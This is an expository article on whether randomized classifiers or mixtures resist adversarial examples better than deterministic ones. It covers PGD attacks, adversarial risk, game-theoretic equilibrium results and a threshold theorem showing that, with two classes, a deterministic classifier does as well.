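# Whether randomized classifiers can beat deterministic ones against adversarial examples

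## The game between a classifier and an attacker

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into "cat" and "dog" or files into "harmless" and "malware". Most classifiers are deterministic, meaning that the same input always gets the same label. A randomized classifier gives each input a probability for every label and then draws the label at random, so the same photograph may be labeled "cat" on one run and "dog" on the next. This brings no benefit on ordinary inputs, but people study it as a defense against attackers. An attacker who knows a classifier's full rule can tailor an input to get a wrong label, and this may be harder when the rule is chosen at random after the input.

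Researchers have disagreed since 2020 about whether randomized classifiers are harder to attack. Some have argued from game theory that randomizing lowers the error an attacker can force. Others have proved that, at least with two classes, some deterministic classifier does just as well. Much of the improvement that experimenters first measured disappeared when other people attacked the same classifiers with better methods.

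### Adversarial examples, PGD and adversarial training

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a neural network labelled correctly and searched for changes that a person would hardly notice but that would flip the label. They found one for every image they tried, and called the altered images adversarial examples. On pictures of handwritten digits, random noise heavy enough to make the digits hard to read still left the network labelling about half of them correctly, while tailored changes about a sixteenth as large caused an error every time. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data. Choosing at random among several networks gives no protection if one change fools them all.

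Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the weakness to small changes adding up. A linear classifier sums weighted pixel values. If there are n pixels and their weights have average size m, an attacker who shifts each pixel by ε, in whichever direction does damage, changes the sum by εmn. With enough pixels that is a large change, even though each pixel changes only slightly. They argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same attack to work, and showed it on the image classifier GoogLeNet with an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

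This ε is the perturbation budget, the largest distance the attacker may move an input. Researchers usually measure the distance either as the largest change to any one pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm) or as straight-line distance (the ℓ2 norm). *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) gives 0.031 as a typical ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, this is about 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The paper gives 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 as typical ℓ2 budgets.

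Finding a damaging change within the budget is a search problem, and the standard tool for it is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of it as

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\right).$$

Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label y. Its gradient gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. The attacker moves every pixel a distance α in that direction, and the projection Π then brings any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back within that limit. The attacker repeats this for a set number of steps, often starting from a random point. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times around each of several images and found that the final losses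 clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They tested only single networks, so their evidence may not apply when PGD is used against several networks at once.

In adversarial training, the trainer repeatedly attacks the current network and then adjusts it to label the attacked inputs correctly. Mądry and colleagues describe this as choosing the network's parameters to minimize the largest loss the attacker can cause. Adversarial training helps a good deal but is far from a complete defence. In Pinot and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network labelled 88% of untouched images correctly and none of the images attacked with PGD. An adversarially trained network labelled 83% of the untouched images and 42% of the attacked ones correctly.

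### Adversarial risk

To compare defences, researchers need a number that does not depend on the skill of a particular attacker. For a deterministic classifier h that number is the adversarial risk,

$$R_\varepsilon(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{h(x')\neq y\}\Big].$$

The symbol **1**{…} equals 1 when the classifier's label is wrong and 0 when it is right. If some altered input x′ within distance ε of the original makes the label wrong, the attacker picks it. The expectation averages over inputs and their true labels, so the adversarial risk is the share of inputs that lie within ε of one the classifier mislabels.

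A mixture is a randomized classifier that holds several fixed classifiers h₁, …, h_M and, for each input, draws one of them with set probabilities q₁, …, q_M. Its adversarial risk is

$$R_\varepsilon(q)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{i=1}^{M} q_i\,\mathbf{1}\{h_i(x')\neq y\}\Big].$$

For other randomized classifiers, such as those that add noise to the input, the probability of a wrong label at x′ replaces the sum.

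The average over the draw is taken inside the attacker's maximum because of the threat model, the agreed list of what the attacker knows and can do. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) gives the attacker the architecture, the gradients, any preprocessing, the probabilities, and unlimited queries. The attacker lacks only the outcome of the draw. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) also requires the draw to be independent of the input, since otherwise an attacker could influence it. The attacker therefore has to choose a single x′ and accept whatever error rate it produces across the members.

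Moving the sum outside the maximum models an attacker who sees which member of the mixture was drawn and chooses x′ to fool it. Against this attacker, a mixture's risk is the weighted average of its members' risks, so it cannot be lower than the risk of the best member. A mixture can therefore beat its best member only if the attacker doesn't know which member was drawn. The definition also measures the expected error of a single attempt, so it doesn't cover an attacker who keeps trying until an attack succeeds.

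Papers mostly report robust accuracy, which is one minus the adversarial risk. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so experimenters run an attack such as PGD and count the inputs the network still classifies correctly. The attack may miss a change that would cause an error, so if the measured robust accuracy is 55%, the true value is 55% or less, and how much less depends on the attack.

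### Mixtures and voting ensembles

There is an older way to use several classifiers, which is to run all of them and combine the results. That is a voting ensemble, and it is deterministic. Suppose three networks look at one photograph of a cat and produce these scores:

| Member | Score for "cat" | Score for "dog" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.6 | 0.4 | cat |
| f₂ | 0.7 | 0.3 | cat |
| f₃ | 0.1 | 0.9 | dog |

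An equal-probability mixture runs one of the three classifiers and outputs "cat" two times in three. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) defines a voting ensemble as one that adds up its members' scores. That ensemble gets 1.4 for "cat" against 1.6 for "dog" and outputs "dog" every time. An ensemble that counts labels instead gets two votes to one for "cat" and outputs "cat" every time. The chance of error on this photograph is therefore a third, one or zero, depending on how the owner combines the same three classifiers.

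Whether a majority vote or a mixture is safer under attack depends on how the members fail. Suppose the attacker can fool any one of the three members but no two with the same change. Then a majority vote over labels is always right, while the mixture errs a third of the time. If some change fools two members but none fools all three, the vote is always wrong and the mixture errs two thirds of the time. Pinot and colleagues draw the same contrast between a majority, which overrides the other votes, and a mixture, in which every member keeps its weight whatever the others output.

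Mixtures also need less computation than voting ensembles, which is one reason to want them to work. A mixture runs only one network per input, however many it contains. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, recent voting ensembles built for robustness need four to five times the computation of a single network.

### Matching pennies

The attacker and the defender (the classifier's owner) play a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains, the other loses. Etessami (2026), in *2-Player Zero-Sum Games and the Minimax Theorem*, notes that a single table of numbers can describe any such game with finitely many moves. A pure strategy is a single move, and a mixed strategy assigns a probability to each move. A best response is a move that does as well as possible against the other player's strategy.

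In the game of matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, and one of them wins if the coins match. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues apply this structure to an input that two classifiers, f₁ and f₂, both label correctly. The attacker can fool either classifier with a change within the budget, but no allowed change fools both. The table gives the resulting error.

| | Attacker uses the change that fools f₁ | Attacker uses the change that fools f₂ |
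|---|---|---|
| Defender runs f₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Defender runs f₂ | 0 | 1 |

Such an input is in a matching-penny configuration. In matching pennies, the players reveal their coins at the same time, but here the defender moves first by deploying a classifier that the attacker can study. If the defender always uses f₁, the attacker applies the change that fools f₁, and the error is 1. Always using f₂ is just as bad. If the defender uses f₁ with probability q and f₂ otherwise, the attacker can force an error of q by targeting f₁ or 1 − q by targeting f₂, and will choose the larger. The defender therefore does best at q = ½, where the error is ½ whichever classifier the attacker targets. Using f₁ with probability ½ + δ raises the error the attacker can force by δ. With M classifiers, no two of which are fooled by the same change, choosing uniformly at random reduces the forced error to 1/M.

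The attacker moves second, so it does not need to randomize. According to course notes from Stanford CS221, when one player's mixed strategy is known, the other player always has a pure strategy that is a best response. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) confirm this for adversarial examples in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*. They show that against any given randomized classifier, an attacker who always alters a given input in the same way can do as much damage as one who chooses among alterations at random.

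Moving second never hurts, because the second player can always ignore what the first has revealed. Write L(a, b) for the error when the defender plays a and the attacker plays b. Then

$$\max_b\min_a L(a,b)\ \le\ \min_a\max_b L(a,b).$$

This is the minimax inequality. The attacker commits first on the left side, and the defender commits first on the right. With pure strategies in matching pennies, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1, so the defender always loses if it commits first. With mixed strategies, both sides equal ½. Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin present von Neumann's minimax theorem, which guarantees that the two sides are equal in every finite zero-sum game when both players can mix. This guarantee does not extend to infinite games. In an example from MIT notes, two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins, so whoever reveals a mixed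 strategy first will usually lose. The adversarial game is also infinite, so the existence of a mixed equilibrium needs a separate proof.

### Attacking a classifier that draws at random

PGD needs a gradient, and a randomized classifier has a different one on every run, so an attack based on the gradient from a single run may fail on the next. Attackers can address this with expectation over transformation, which was developed for a different purpose. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to make physical objects that would fool a classifier from any viewpoint, by maximizing the average success over random viewpoints, lighting and camera noise. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can sample some transformations at each step, compute a gradient for each and take the mean. Athalye and colleagues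 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern optimized this way, and the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in 2.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) applied the method to defences that randomize. They examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven owed their apparent strength to gradients that were missing, misleading or random. With attacks suited to each defence, they broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Since then, there has been good reason to doubt untested claims that randomness makes a classifier robust.

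An attacker can compute the average gradient of a finite mixture exactly, without sampling. If the members have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the attacker adds 0.8 times the gradient of the first member's loss to 0.2 times the gradient of the second's. Pinot and colleagues tested their mixtures this way, noting that too small a sample can bias the attack. PGD with this averaging, over either the members' losses or their outputs, is called adaptive PGD. The averaged direction can lead to a change that fools none of the members, even though this looks like the natural attack on a mixture.

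### The question

Meunier and colleagues write V_det for the lowest adversarial risk that deterministic classifiers in a given family can attain or approach, and V_rand for the same quantity when the classifier is drawn at random from the family. V_rand is never above V_det, because a randomized classifier can put all its probability on one member. When the attacker's budget is zero, the two are equal, because a randomized classifier's error is the average of its members' errors, and at least one member does no worse than that average. The open question is whether V_rand is strictly lower when the attacker has a positive budget.

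The answer depends on the family of classifiers, as one of their examples shows. Half the data sit at the point 0 on a line and belong to class −1. The other half belong to class +1 and are split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker may move any point by at most 1. The family contains two classifiers, one that outputs +1 only to the left of −½ and one that outputs +1 only to the right of ½. Each has an ordinary error of ¼ and an adversarial risk of 1. Randomization helps here, since an even mixture of the two has an adversarial risk of ¾. The attacker can move each point at 0 either left or right, but either move fools only one of the classifiers.

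A deterministic rule that always outputs −1 gets every +1 point wrong and every −1 point right, whatever the attacker does, so its adversarial risk is ½. No classifier can do better, because the attacker can move all the data to 0, where the classes can't be told apart. So although the mixture beats both of its members, it does worse than this constant rule, which was not included in the comparison.

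A claim that randomization helps must therefore specify which deterministic classifiers it uses for comparison. These may be the members of the mixture, the whole base family from which it could have drawn (such as all linear classifiers or all networks of a certain size), or all deterministic classifiers, including voting ensembles outside the base family. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues attribute part of the apparent conflict in the literature to this choice, because the theorems in favour of deterministic classifiers allow very large families, often every measurable function, while practitioners train within much smaller ones.

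## The case that randomization strictly helps

The main theoretical case for randomized classifiers rests on two papers that treat adversarial examples as a game. In 2020, Pinot and colleagues proved that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture of classifiers does better, provided the attacker is penalized for altering inputs. In 2021, Meunier and colleagues removed the penalty and proved that a defender who randomizes can do essentially as well as one who sees the attack before choosing a classifier.

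Earlier game models restricted the players' choices more. Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, had each player choose the parameters of a probability distribution. They showed that an equilibrium exists if each player's expected loss is continuous and, roughly speaking, has a single valley in that player's own parameters. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, gave the defender a finite list of classifiers and computed near-equilibrium strategies for an attacker who picks at random among several changes to the input.

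### When attacks are free

Pinot and colleagues' game has two classes, −1 and +1. A classifier labels each input with the sign of a continuous function, so a boundary separates the inputs it labels +1 from those it labels −1. Every region of the input space contains at least a few inputs of each class. The attacker chooses a rule that moves each input by at most ε and can depend on the input's true label.

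A pure equilibrium is a pair of one classifier and one attack from which neither player gains by changing alone. If such a pair exists, mixing classifiers cannot help. A mixture's error against the equilibrium attack is the average of its members' errors, and no member does better against that attack than the equilibrium classifier. The best attack on the mixture does at least as much damage, so the mixture's worst-case error is at least as high as the equilibrium classifier's. Showing that randomization helps therefore requires showing that the game has no pure equilibrium.

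When the attacker faces no penalty for changing inputs, the game can have an equilibrium with a deterministic classifier. Pinot and colleagues illustrate this with two bell curves. For a numerical version, suppose that the inputs are points on a line and the two classes are equally common. Each class follows a bell curve of standard deviation 1, with class −1 centred on −2 and class +1 on 2. The best classifier for ordinary inputs puts its boundary at 0 and mislabels 2.3% of them. An attacker who can move each input by up to 0.5 can shift all of class +1 to the left and all of class −1 to the right by that amount. This raises the error to 6.7%, the most the attacker can cause with this classifier. No other classifier does better against this attack, because the shifted curves, now centred on −1.5 and 1.5, still cross at 0.

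Pinot and colleagues call this equilibrium pathological. Most of the attacker's moves achieve nothing. For example, shifting an input from 3 to 2.5 leaves its label correct. They argue that no real attacker would alter every image a self-driving car might see, including those that no change within the budget could cause to be misclassified.

### When attacks have a price

They therefore subtract a penalty from the attacker's score. If h is the classifier and φ the attack, the players now compete over

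$$R(h,\varphi)-\lambda\,\Omega(\varphi),$$

where R is the error under the attack, Ω measures how much the attacker alters, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the price. Pinot and colleagues study two versions of Ω. The mass penalty is the share of inputs the attacker moves, and they motivate it by the limited number of queries an attacker can send. The norm penalty is the average distance the attacker moves them, a quantity that a widely used attack by Carlini and Wagner also tries to keep small.

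Under the mass penalty, the attacker gains 1 for turning a correct label into an error and loses λ for moving the input, so doing this is always worthwhile. Moving an input that the classifier already mislabels, or one too far from the boundary to cross it, only loses λ. The best attack therefore moves every correctly labelled input within ε of the boundary across it and leaves the rest alone. The best attack under the norm penalty is much the same, except that the attacker moves inputs only as far as the boundary, where they already count as errors and the penalty is smaller.

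The defender's best response to a known attack is to give each region the label that is more common there after the attack. When both classes have probability densities after the attack, the result is the ordinary optimal classifier for the altered data.

These two responses are never optimal against each other. The attacker has pushed every input of class +1 out of the strip that lies within ε of the classifier's boundary on the side labelled +1. The inputs of class −1 in that strip remain, since the classifier already got them wrong and the attacker had no reason to incur a penalty by moving them. The strip now holds only inputs of class −1, so the defender should relabel it. But relabelling moves the boundary, and then the attacker should switch to a different attack. Pinot and colleagues conclude that the game has no pure equilibrium with either penalty, for any λ between 0 and 1.

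This argument does not apply to the bell curves only because the attacker faced no penalty for moving inputs. The attacker also moved class +1 inputs from just beyond the strip into it, which kept class +1 in the majority there and so kept the old boundary optimal. These moves caused no errors, so even a tiny penalty is enough to stop them.

Pinot and colleagues conclude that adversarial training never produces a perfect defence, because the attack that was best before training is no longer best afterwards. They also conclude that an attacker who must commit before seeing the classifier always does strictly worse than one who moves second. This second conclusion requires slightly more than the absence of an equilibrium, because in an infinite game the values of moving first and moving second can be equal even when no pair of strategies attains them.

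### Mixing a classifier with the reply to its attack

The absence of a pure equilibrium leaves room for randomization to help, but does not prove that it does. Pinot and colleagues prove it by building a mixture. Start with any deterministic classifier h₁, find the best attack on it, and let h₂ be the defender's best response to that attack. Then run h₁ with probability α and h₂ with probability 1 − α. Under the mass penalty, the mixture has a strictly lower penalized risk than h₁ whenever

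$$\max(\lambda,\,1-\lambda)<\alpha<1.$$

So h₁ always has more than half the weight. Any α above 0.5 works if λ is 0.5, but α has to exceed 0.9 if λ is 0.1 or 0.9.

In the proof, h₂ is the same as h₁ except that it labels the strip −1. For each kind of input whose score might change, the table gives the highest score the attacker can get after subtracting the penalty.

| Inputs | Attacker's score against h₁ | Attacker's score against the mixture |
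|---|---|---|
| Class +1, in the strip | 1 − λ | 1 − λ |
| Class +1, up to ε beyond the strip | 0 | 0 |
| Class −1, in the strip | 1 | α |
| Class −1, up to ε outside the strip, across the boundary | 1 − λ | α − λ |

The mixture does better on inputs of class −1, because h₂ labels the strip correctly for them. But inputs of class +1 beyond the strip, which used to be safe, become vulnerable, because an attacker can fool h₂ by pushing them into the strip. The attacker gains 1 − α and incurs a penalty of λ, so this isn't worth doing as long as α is above 1 − λ. Under the same condition, it also isn't worth pushing class −1 inputs out of the strip to where both classifiers mislabel them.

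Adding up the table gives an improvement of (1 − α) times the share of all data that belongs to class −1 and lies within ε of the boundary. Since 1 − α must be smaller than λ, the improvement is always less than λ times that share. The proven benefit of mixing therefore goes to zero as λ, the penalty for attacking, goes to zero.

To see what happens at the limit with the bell curves, suppose h₁ has its boundary at 0 and h₂ has its boundary at 0.5, and the classifier uses h₁ with probability 0.9. With λ = 0.2, this mixture satisfies the condition on α.

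| | h₁ alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Penalized risk, λ = 0.2 | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| Adversarial risk, attacks free | 6.7% | 6.9% |

When attacks carry no penalty, the attacker pushes inputs of class +1 into the strip, and these outnumber the inputs of class −1 that the mixture protects. The mixture is then slightly worse than the classifier it was meant to improve.

The same holds beyond bell curves. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, proved that the two-class game without penalties has a pure equilibrium in ordinary Euclidean space whenever the defender may label any region either way. By the argument above, no mixture can then beat the best deterministic classifier. The penalty is therefore essential to Pinot and colleagues' result, though summaries do not always mention it. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) presents the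 result as a better worst-case guarantee against an attacker who uses deterministic strategies. That restriction makes no difference, because an attacker who knows the mixture has no need to randomize.

The restriction is plausible, since real attackers have limited time and may want to avoid detection. But researchers normally report adversarial risk for an attacker who can freely use the whole budget, and the theorem does not show that a mixture lowers that risk.

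A version of the theorem holds for the norm penalty, with a harder condition on the weights. Under this penalty a very short move is almost free, so an attacker could cheaply push inputs across the far edge of the strip. Pinot and colleagues deal with this by having h₂ relabel only a part of the strip that stays at least a distance δ away from that edge. Entering the relabelled part from beyond the strip then costs at least λδ. The condition on α becomes

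$$\max\big(1-\lambda\delta,\ \lambda(\varepsilon-\delta)\big)<\alpha<1.$$

With λ = 0.2 and δ = 0.25, for example, h₁ needs more than 95% of the weight.

They also compare mixing with adversarial training in a small drawn example with two kinds of points, stars and crosses. The attacker can fool the best ordinary classifier on eight points. Adversarial training moves the boundary, which protects five of them but exposes four others, leaving seven. An even mixture halves the attacker's chances on six of the eight points and exposes three new ones to attacks that work half the time, for an expected total of 6.5. This shows how changing a label half the time can give the attacker fewer expected successes than changing it every time. But the example compares the mixture with only two deterministic classifiers, and a different boundary might get below 6.5.

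Pinot and colleagues developed a training method from the theorem, Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT), which builds h₁ and h₂ as neural networks. The proof covers only exact best responses and two classes, whereas BAT approximates the responses by training and was meant for image sets with ten or a hundred classes. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (2025), Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, including Pinot, observe that much of the theory was still limited to two classes.

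### Why the attacker might flip a coin

Pinot and colleagues left open whether the game has an equilibrium when both players randomize. Meunier and colleagues studied that question for the game without penalties, starting with the three-point example from the previous section. Here f₁ is the classifier that outputs +1 only on the left, and f₂ is the one that outputs +1 only on the right. The table shows the error the attacker can force at each point.

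| Inputs | Share of data | f₁ alone | f₂ alone | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class −1 at 0 | ½ | 1 (move to −1) | 1 (move to 1) | ½ (move to either) |
| Class +1 at −1 | ¼ | 1 (move to 0) | 1 (already wrong) | 1 (move to 0) |
| Class +1 at 1 | ¼ | 1 (already wrong) | 1 (move to 0) | 1 (move to 0) |
| Adversarial risk | | 1 | 1 | ¾ |

The mixture's whole advantage comes from the points at 0, which are in a matching-penny configuration. At the other two points, it does no better than f₁ or f₂.

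Now suppose the attacker always moves the points at 0 to the right. This attack is as good as any other against the even mixture. But a defender who learns of it can switch to always using f₁, which still outputs −1 at the point 1. The only errors left are on class +1, and the risk falls to ½. The even mixture and this attack are therefore not in equilibrium.

The attacker can fix this by flipping a coin for each point at 0 to decide whether to move it left or right. Whichever classifier the defender runs, it mislabels half of those points and all the points of class +1, so the risk is ¾. The defender can't gain by changing the mixture, and the attacker can't raise the mixture's risk above ¾, so this is a mixed Nash equilibrium. The mixture's risk was already ¾ without the coin, which only removes a pattern that the defender could have exploited.

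An attacker who moves second does not need to randomize, because the defender can no longer respond to the attack. Attackers usually move second in practice, so randomized attacks are mainly useful for proving what the defender can achieve.

### No duality gap

The coin also suggests how to prove that an equilibrium exists in general. Pinot and colleagues had described an attack as a function that moves each input to one new point. They saw no way to apply the standard theorems to randomized attacks of this kind, because their game did not meet required conditions such as compactness. Meunier and colleagues instead describe an attack by the distribution Q of the data after the attack. The attacker may then split the data at a point and move the pieces to different places, as long as each piece moves at most ε and keeps its true label.

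The set of distributions the attacker can produce in this way is convex, meaning that the attacker can also produce any weighted average of two distributions in the set by choosing between the two attacks at random. The set is also compact, which here means that any infinite sequence of distributions in it has a subsequence that converges to a distribution in the set. The fixed budget guarantees compactness because it stops the attacker from moving data arbitrarily far.

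On the other side, the defender chooses a probability distribution μ over the classifiers θ in the family. The expected loss is an average over both μ and Q, so it is linear in each of them when the other is held fixed. For a linear payoff of this kind, a minimax theorem by Fan says that the order of play doesn't matter if one player's set is convex and compact and the other's is convex:

$$\inf_{\mu}\ \max_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta,(x,y))\big]\;=\;\max_{Q}\ \inf_{\mu}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta,(x,y))\big].$$

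Here ℓ is the loss, for instance 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and "inf" is the lowest value the defender can attain or approach. The left side is V_rand, the lowest adversarial risk available to a defender who randomizes and moves first. The right side is the risk the defender would face if the attacker had to move first. The theorem shows that the two sides are equal, which means there is no duality gap.

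The theorem requires only the attacker's set to be compact, so it applies to very large families of classifiers, such as all settings of a neural network's weights. The order of play can matter when neither player's set is compact, as in the game from the MIT notes where the player who names the larger whole number wins.

The theorem's other assumptions are mild. The loss must be non-negative and bounded above. It must also be upper semicontinuous in the input, so that it never jumps upward as the input moves away from a point. For two-class networks with continuous activation functions, counting an input exactly on the boundary as an error is enough to ensure this. The inputs must belong to a space where closed balls are compact, as they are for images or any other fixed-length list of numbers. The theorem puts no penalty on the attacker and is not limited to two classes.

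There is always an attack that attains the maximum, but the defender may only be able to approach the minimum. In that case the equilibrium is approximate, meaning that for any δ > 0 some mixture comes within δ of the best possible risk. The equilibrium is exact if the family of classifiers is finite, or if the set of parameters is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in the parameters. Lower semicontinuity excludes losses that jump upward at a single parameter setting, as the 0–1 loss of a neural network generally does at the setting where the boundary first touches an input. For networks, then, the theorem by itself guarantees only an approximate equilibrium.

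### What the theorem leaves open

Once the attacker has committed to a distribution Q, the defender gains nothing from randomizing, because some single classifier does at least as well against Q as the average of several. So the right side of the equation has the same value whether or not the defender may randomize. Meunier and colleagues write D for this value and obtain

$$D=V_{\mathrm{rand}}\le V_{\mathrm{det}}.$$

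By randomizing, a defender can therefore remove the whole disadvantage of moving first, which is the gap between V_det and D. In the three-point example, a deterministic defender who moves first has a risk of 1 and D is ¾, so randomizing lowers the risk by ¼. (The constant rule that always outputs −1 has a risk of ½, but it is not in the family.) In other families V_det may already equal D, in which case randomizing does not lower the risk.

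Meunier and colleagues describe two cases in which randomization does not help. In the first, every input of one class lies more than 2ε from every input of the other. A rule that assigns each input to the nearer class then has zero adversarial risk, because the attacker can never bring an input closer to the wrong class. In the second, the loss is convex in the classifier's parameters and the parameters form a convex set. A defender can then replace a mixture with the single classifier whose parameters are the average of its members', and the loss does not rise at any input. Meunier and colleagues give the convex case little weight because others had proved that no convex loss is a reliable stand-in for the 0–1 loss under adversarial attack.

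The theorem is weaker support for randomization than it may look, because it gives only a "less than or equal to" and does not identify the families for which the inequality is strict. Meunier and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that their result suggests a substantial benefit but that necessary and sufficient conditions for needing randomization have yet to be found. Pinot and colleagues' theorem does not supply those conditions either, since its strict inequality depends on the penalty for attacking.

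### Ten linear classifiers

For a finite list of classifiers the question becomes one of computation, and Meunier and colleagues give a method for finding the best weights. The defender starts with equal weights and works out the best attack on the current mixture. Each member's error on the attacked data then shows how to change the weights: members with high error lose weight relative to the others. If there are L classifiers, the loss never exceeds M, and each attack is accurate to within δ, then after T rounds the best mixture found so far is within

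$$2\delta+\frac{2M\sqrt{L}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

of the optimum. With ten classifiers, exact attacks and the 0–1 loss, 4,000 rounds are enough to guarantee a risk within 0.1 of the lowest possible.

The hard part is finding the attack, the change that fools the largest weighted share of a mixture. This is NP-hard in general, even when every member is linear, so no known method solves all cases in reasonable time. Perdomo and Singer had already found the same difficulty and shown that it goes away if the number of linear classifiers stays fixed as the input dimension grows. Meunier and colleagues assume in their guarantee that a good enough attack is available.

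They tested the method on points in a plane, where they could search thoroughly for attacks. Class −1 formed a round cloud centred at the origin. Class +1 formed two clouds of the same shape, centred 3 units to the left and right of the origin. They drew 1,000 training points and generated ten random linear classifiers, each with an ordinary error below 0.4. To attack a point, they tried 1,000 random positions within the budget and kept the most damaging one.

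For small budgets, the best mixture did no better than the best single classifier, but once ε exceeded 2, its adversarial risk was strictly lower. The attack was close to exhaustive, so a weak attack is unlikely to explain the gain, as it may in experiments with image networks. The layout is a blurred version of the three-point example, with one class in the middle and the other on both sides, so no single straight line can separate them. The 0.4 limit on ordinary error excluded the rule that labels the whole plane −1, which has an ordinary error of ½ and an adversarial risk of ½ at any budget.

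## The case that a deterministic classifier does as well when there are two classes

In the three-point example, the mixture beat both of its members but lost to a rule that always outputs −1. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved in 2023 that for every randomized two-class classifier, there is a deterministic one whose adversarial risk is equal or lower. Their proof also shows how to build the deterministic classifier.

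### The threshold theorem

The two classes are labeled 0 and 1, and p(x) is the probability that the randomized classifier outputs 1 on input x. For any α from 0 to 1, the threshold classifier h_α outputs 1 if p(x) is greater than α, and 0 otherwise. It is deterministic because p(x) is fixed for each input, even though the randomized classifier's output can vary.

If p(x) is 0.7, then 70% of the thresholds between 0 and 1 lie below p(x), and the classifiers with those thresholds output 1. The same reasoning applies to any value of p(x), so choosing α uniformly at random and running h_α gives the same label probabilities as the original classifier. Every randomized two-class classifier is therefore equivalent to a mixture of its own threshold classifiers.

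Suppose an attacker can move an input to places where p is as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7. If the true label is 0, the attacker moves the input to where p is 0.7, and the randomized classifier errs with probability 0.7. This move also fools every threshold classifier with α below 0.7, which is 70% of them, and no allowed move fools the others. If the true label is 1, the attacker moves the input to where p is 0.3, and the randomized classifier again errs with probability 0.7. This move fools every threshold classifier with α of 0.3 or more, which is also 70%.

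For an input with true label 0, the general statement is

$$\max_{x'} p(x')=\int_0^1 \max_{x'}\mathbf{1}\{p(x')>\alpha\}\,d\alpha,$$

where x′ ranges over the inputs the attacker can reach. For true label 1, the same equation holds with 1 − p(x′) on the left and the condition p(x′) ≤ α on the right. The maximum can go inside the integral because one move is the best against every threshold at once. An attacker who knew α would gain nothing from knowing it. With the members of an ordinary mixture, by contrast, knowing which one was drawn can help the attacker a great deal.

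Averaging over all inputs and labels gives the theorem:

$$R_\varepsilon(p)\ \ge\ \int_0^1 R_\varepsilon(h_\alpha)\,d\alpha\ \ge\ \inf_\alpha R_\varepsilon(h_\alpha).$$

The second inequality holds because an average cannot be lower than every number that goes into it. So at least one threshold classifier has an adversarial risk no higher than the randomized classifier's.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that the first inequality is an equality if p is continuous or takes only finitely many values. This covers every mixture of finitely many classifiers, and also classifiers that add noise to the input, if the noise has a probability density. The condition is stricter than necessary, because if p approaches its lowest value within the attacker's reach but never attains it, the equation can fail only at the threshold equal to that value, and a single threshold doesn't affect the average.

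The equality means that a randomized classifier can at best tie with its best threshold classifier, and it ties only if almost all the threshold classifiers have the same risk.

### The three-point example again

In the three-point example, the attacker can move any point by up to 1. The even mixture outputs +1 with probability ½ to the left of −½ and to the right of ½, and with probability 0 in between. Thresholding this probability therefore gives only two different classifiers.

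| Threshold | Rule | Class −1 at 0 | Class +1 at −1 and 1 | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below ½ | +1 on both outer sides, −1 in the middle | Wrong (move to −1 or 1) | Wrong (move to 0) | 1 |
| ½ or above | Always −1 | Right | Wrong | ½ |

Each of the two rules applies to half of the thresholds, so their average risk is ¾, the same as the mixture's. Thresholding the mixture's probabilities therefore produces the constant rule, which has a lower risk than the mixture.

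With an even mixture of two classifiers, thresholds below ½ give an "or" rule, which outputs 1 if either member does, and thresholds from ½ up give an "and" rule, which outputs 1 only if both do. On an input in a matching-penny configuration, the "or" rule is safe if the true label is 1, because one member still outputs 1, and the "and" rule is safe if the true label is 0. Each rule fails on the other kind of input, while the mixture errs half the time on both kinds. A deterministic classifier can therefore protect only one kind, but it can protect whichever is more common. In the three-point example, all the matching-penny inputs belong to class −1 (label 0 here), so the "and" rule protects them all.

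This reasoning needs there to be only one wrong label, and the theorem fails with three or more classes.

### From mixtures to votes

For a mixture, p(x) is the total probability of the members that output 1, so the threshold classifier runs every member, computes this total and compares it with α. This is a weighted voting ensemble that counts labels, and its threshold need not be one half. A mixture of M classifiers has at most 2^M different totals, so it gives at most 2^M different ensembles. If the members are equally likely, there are only M ensembles.

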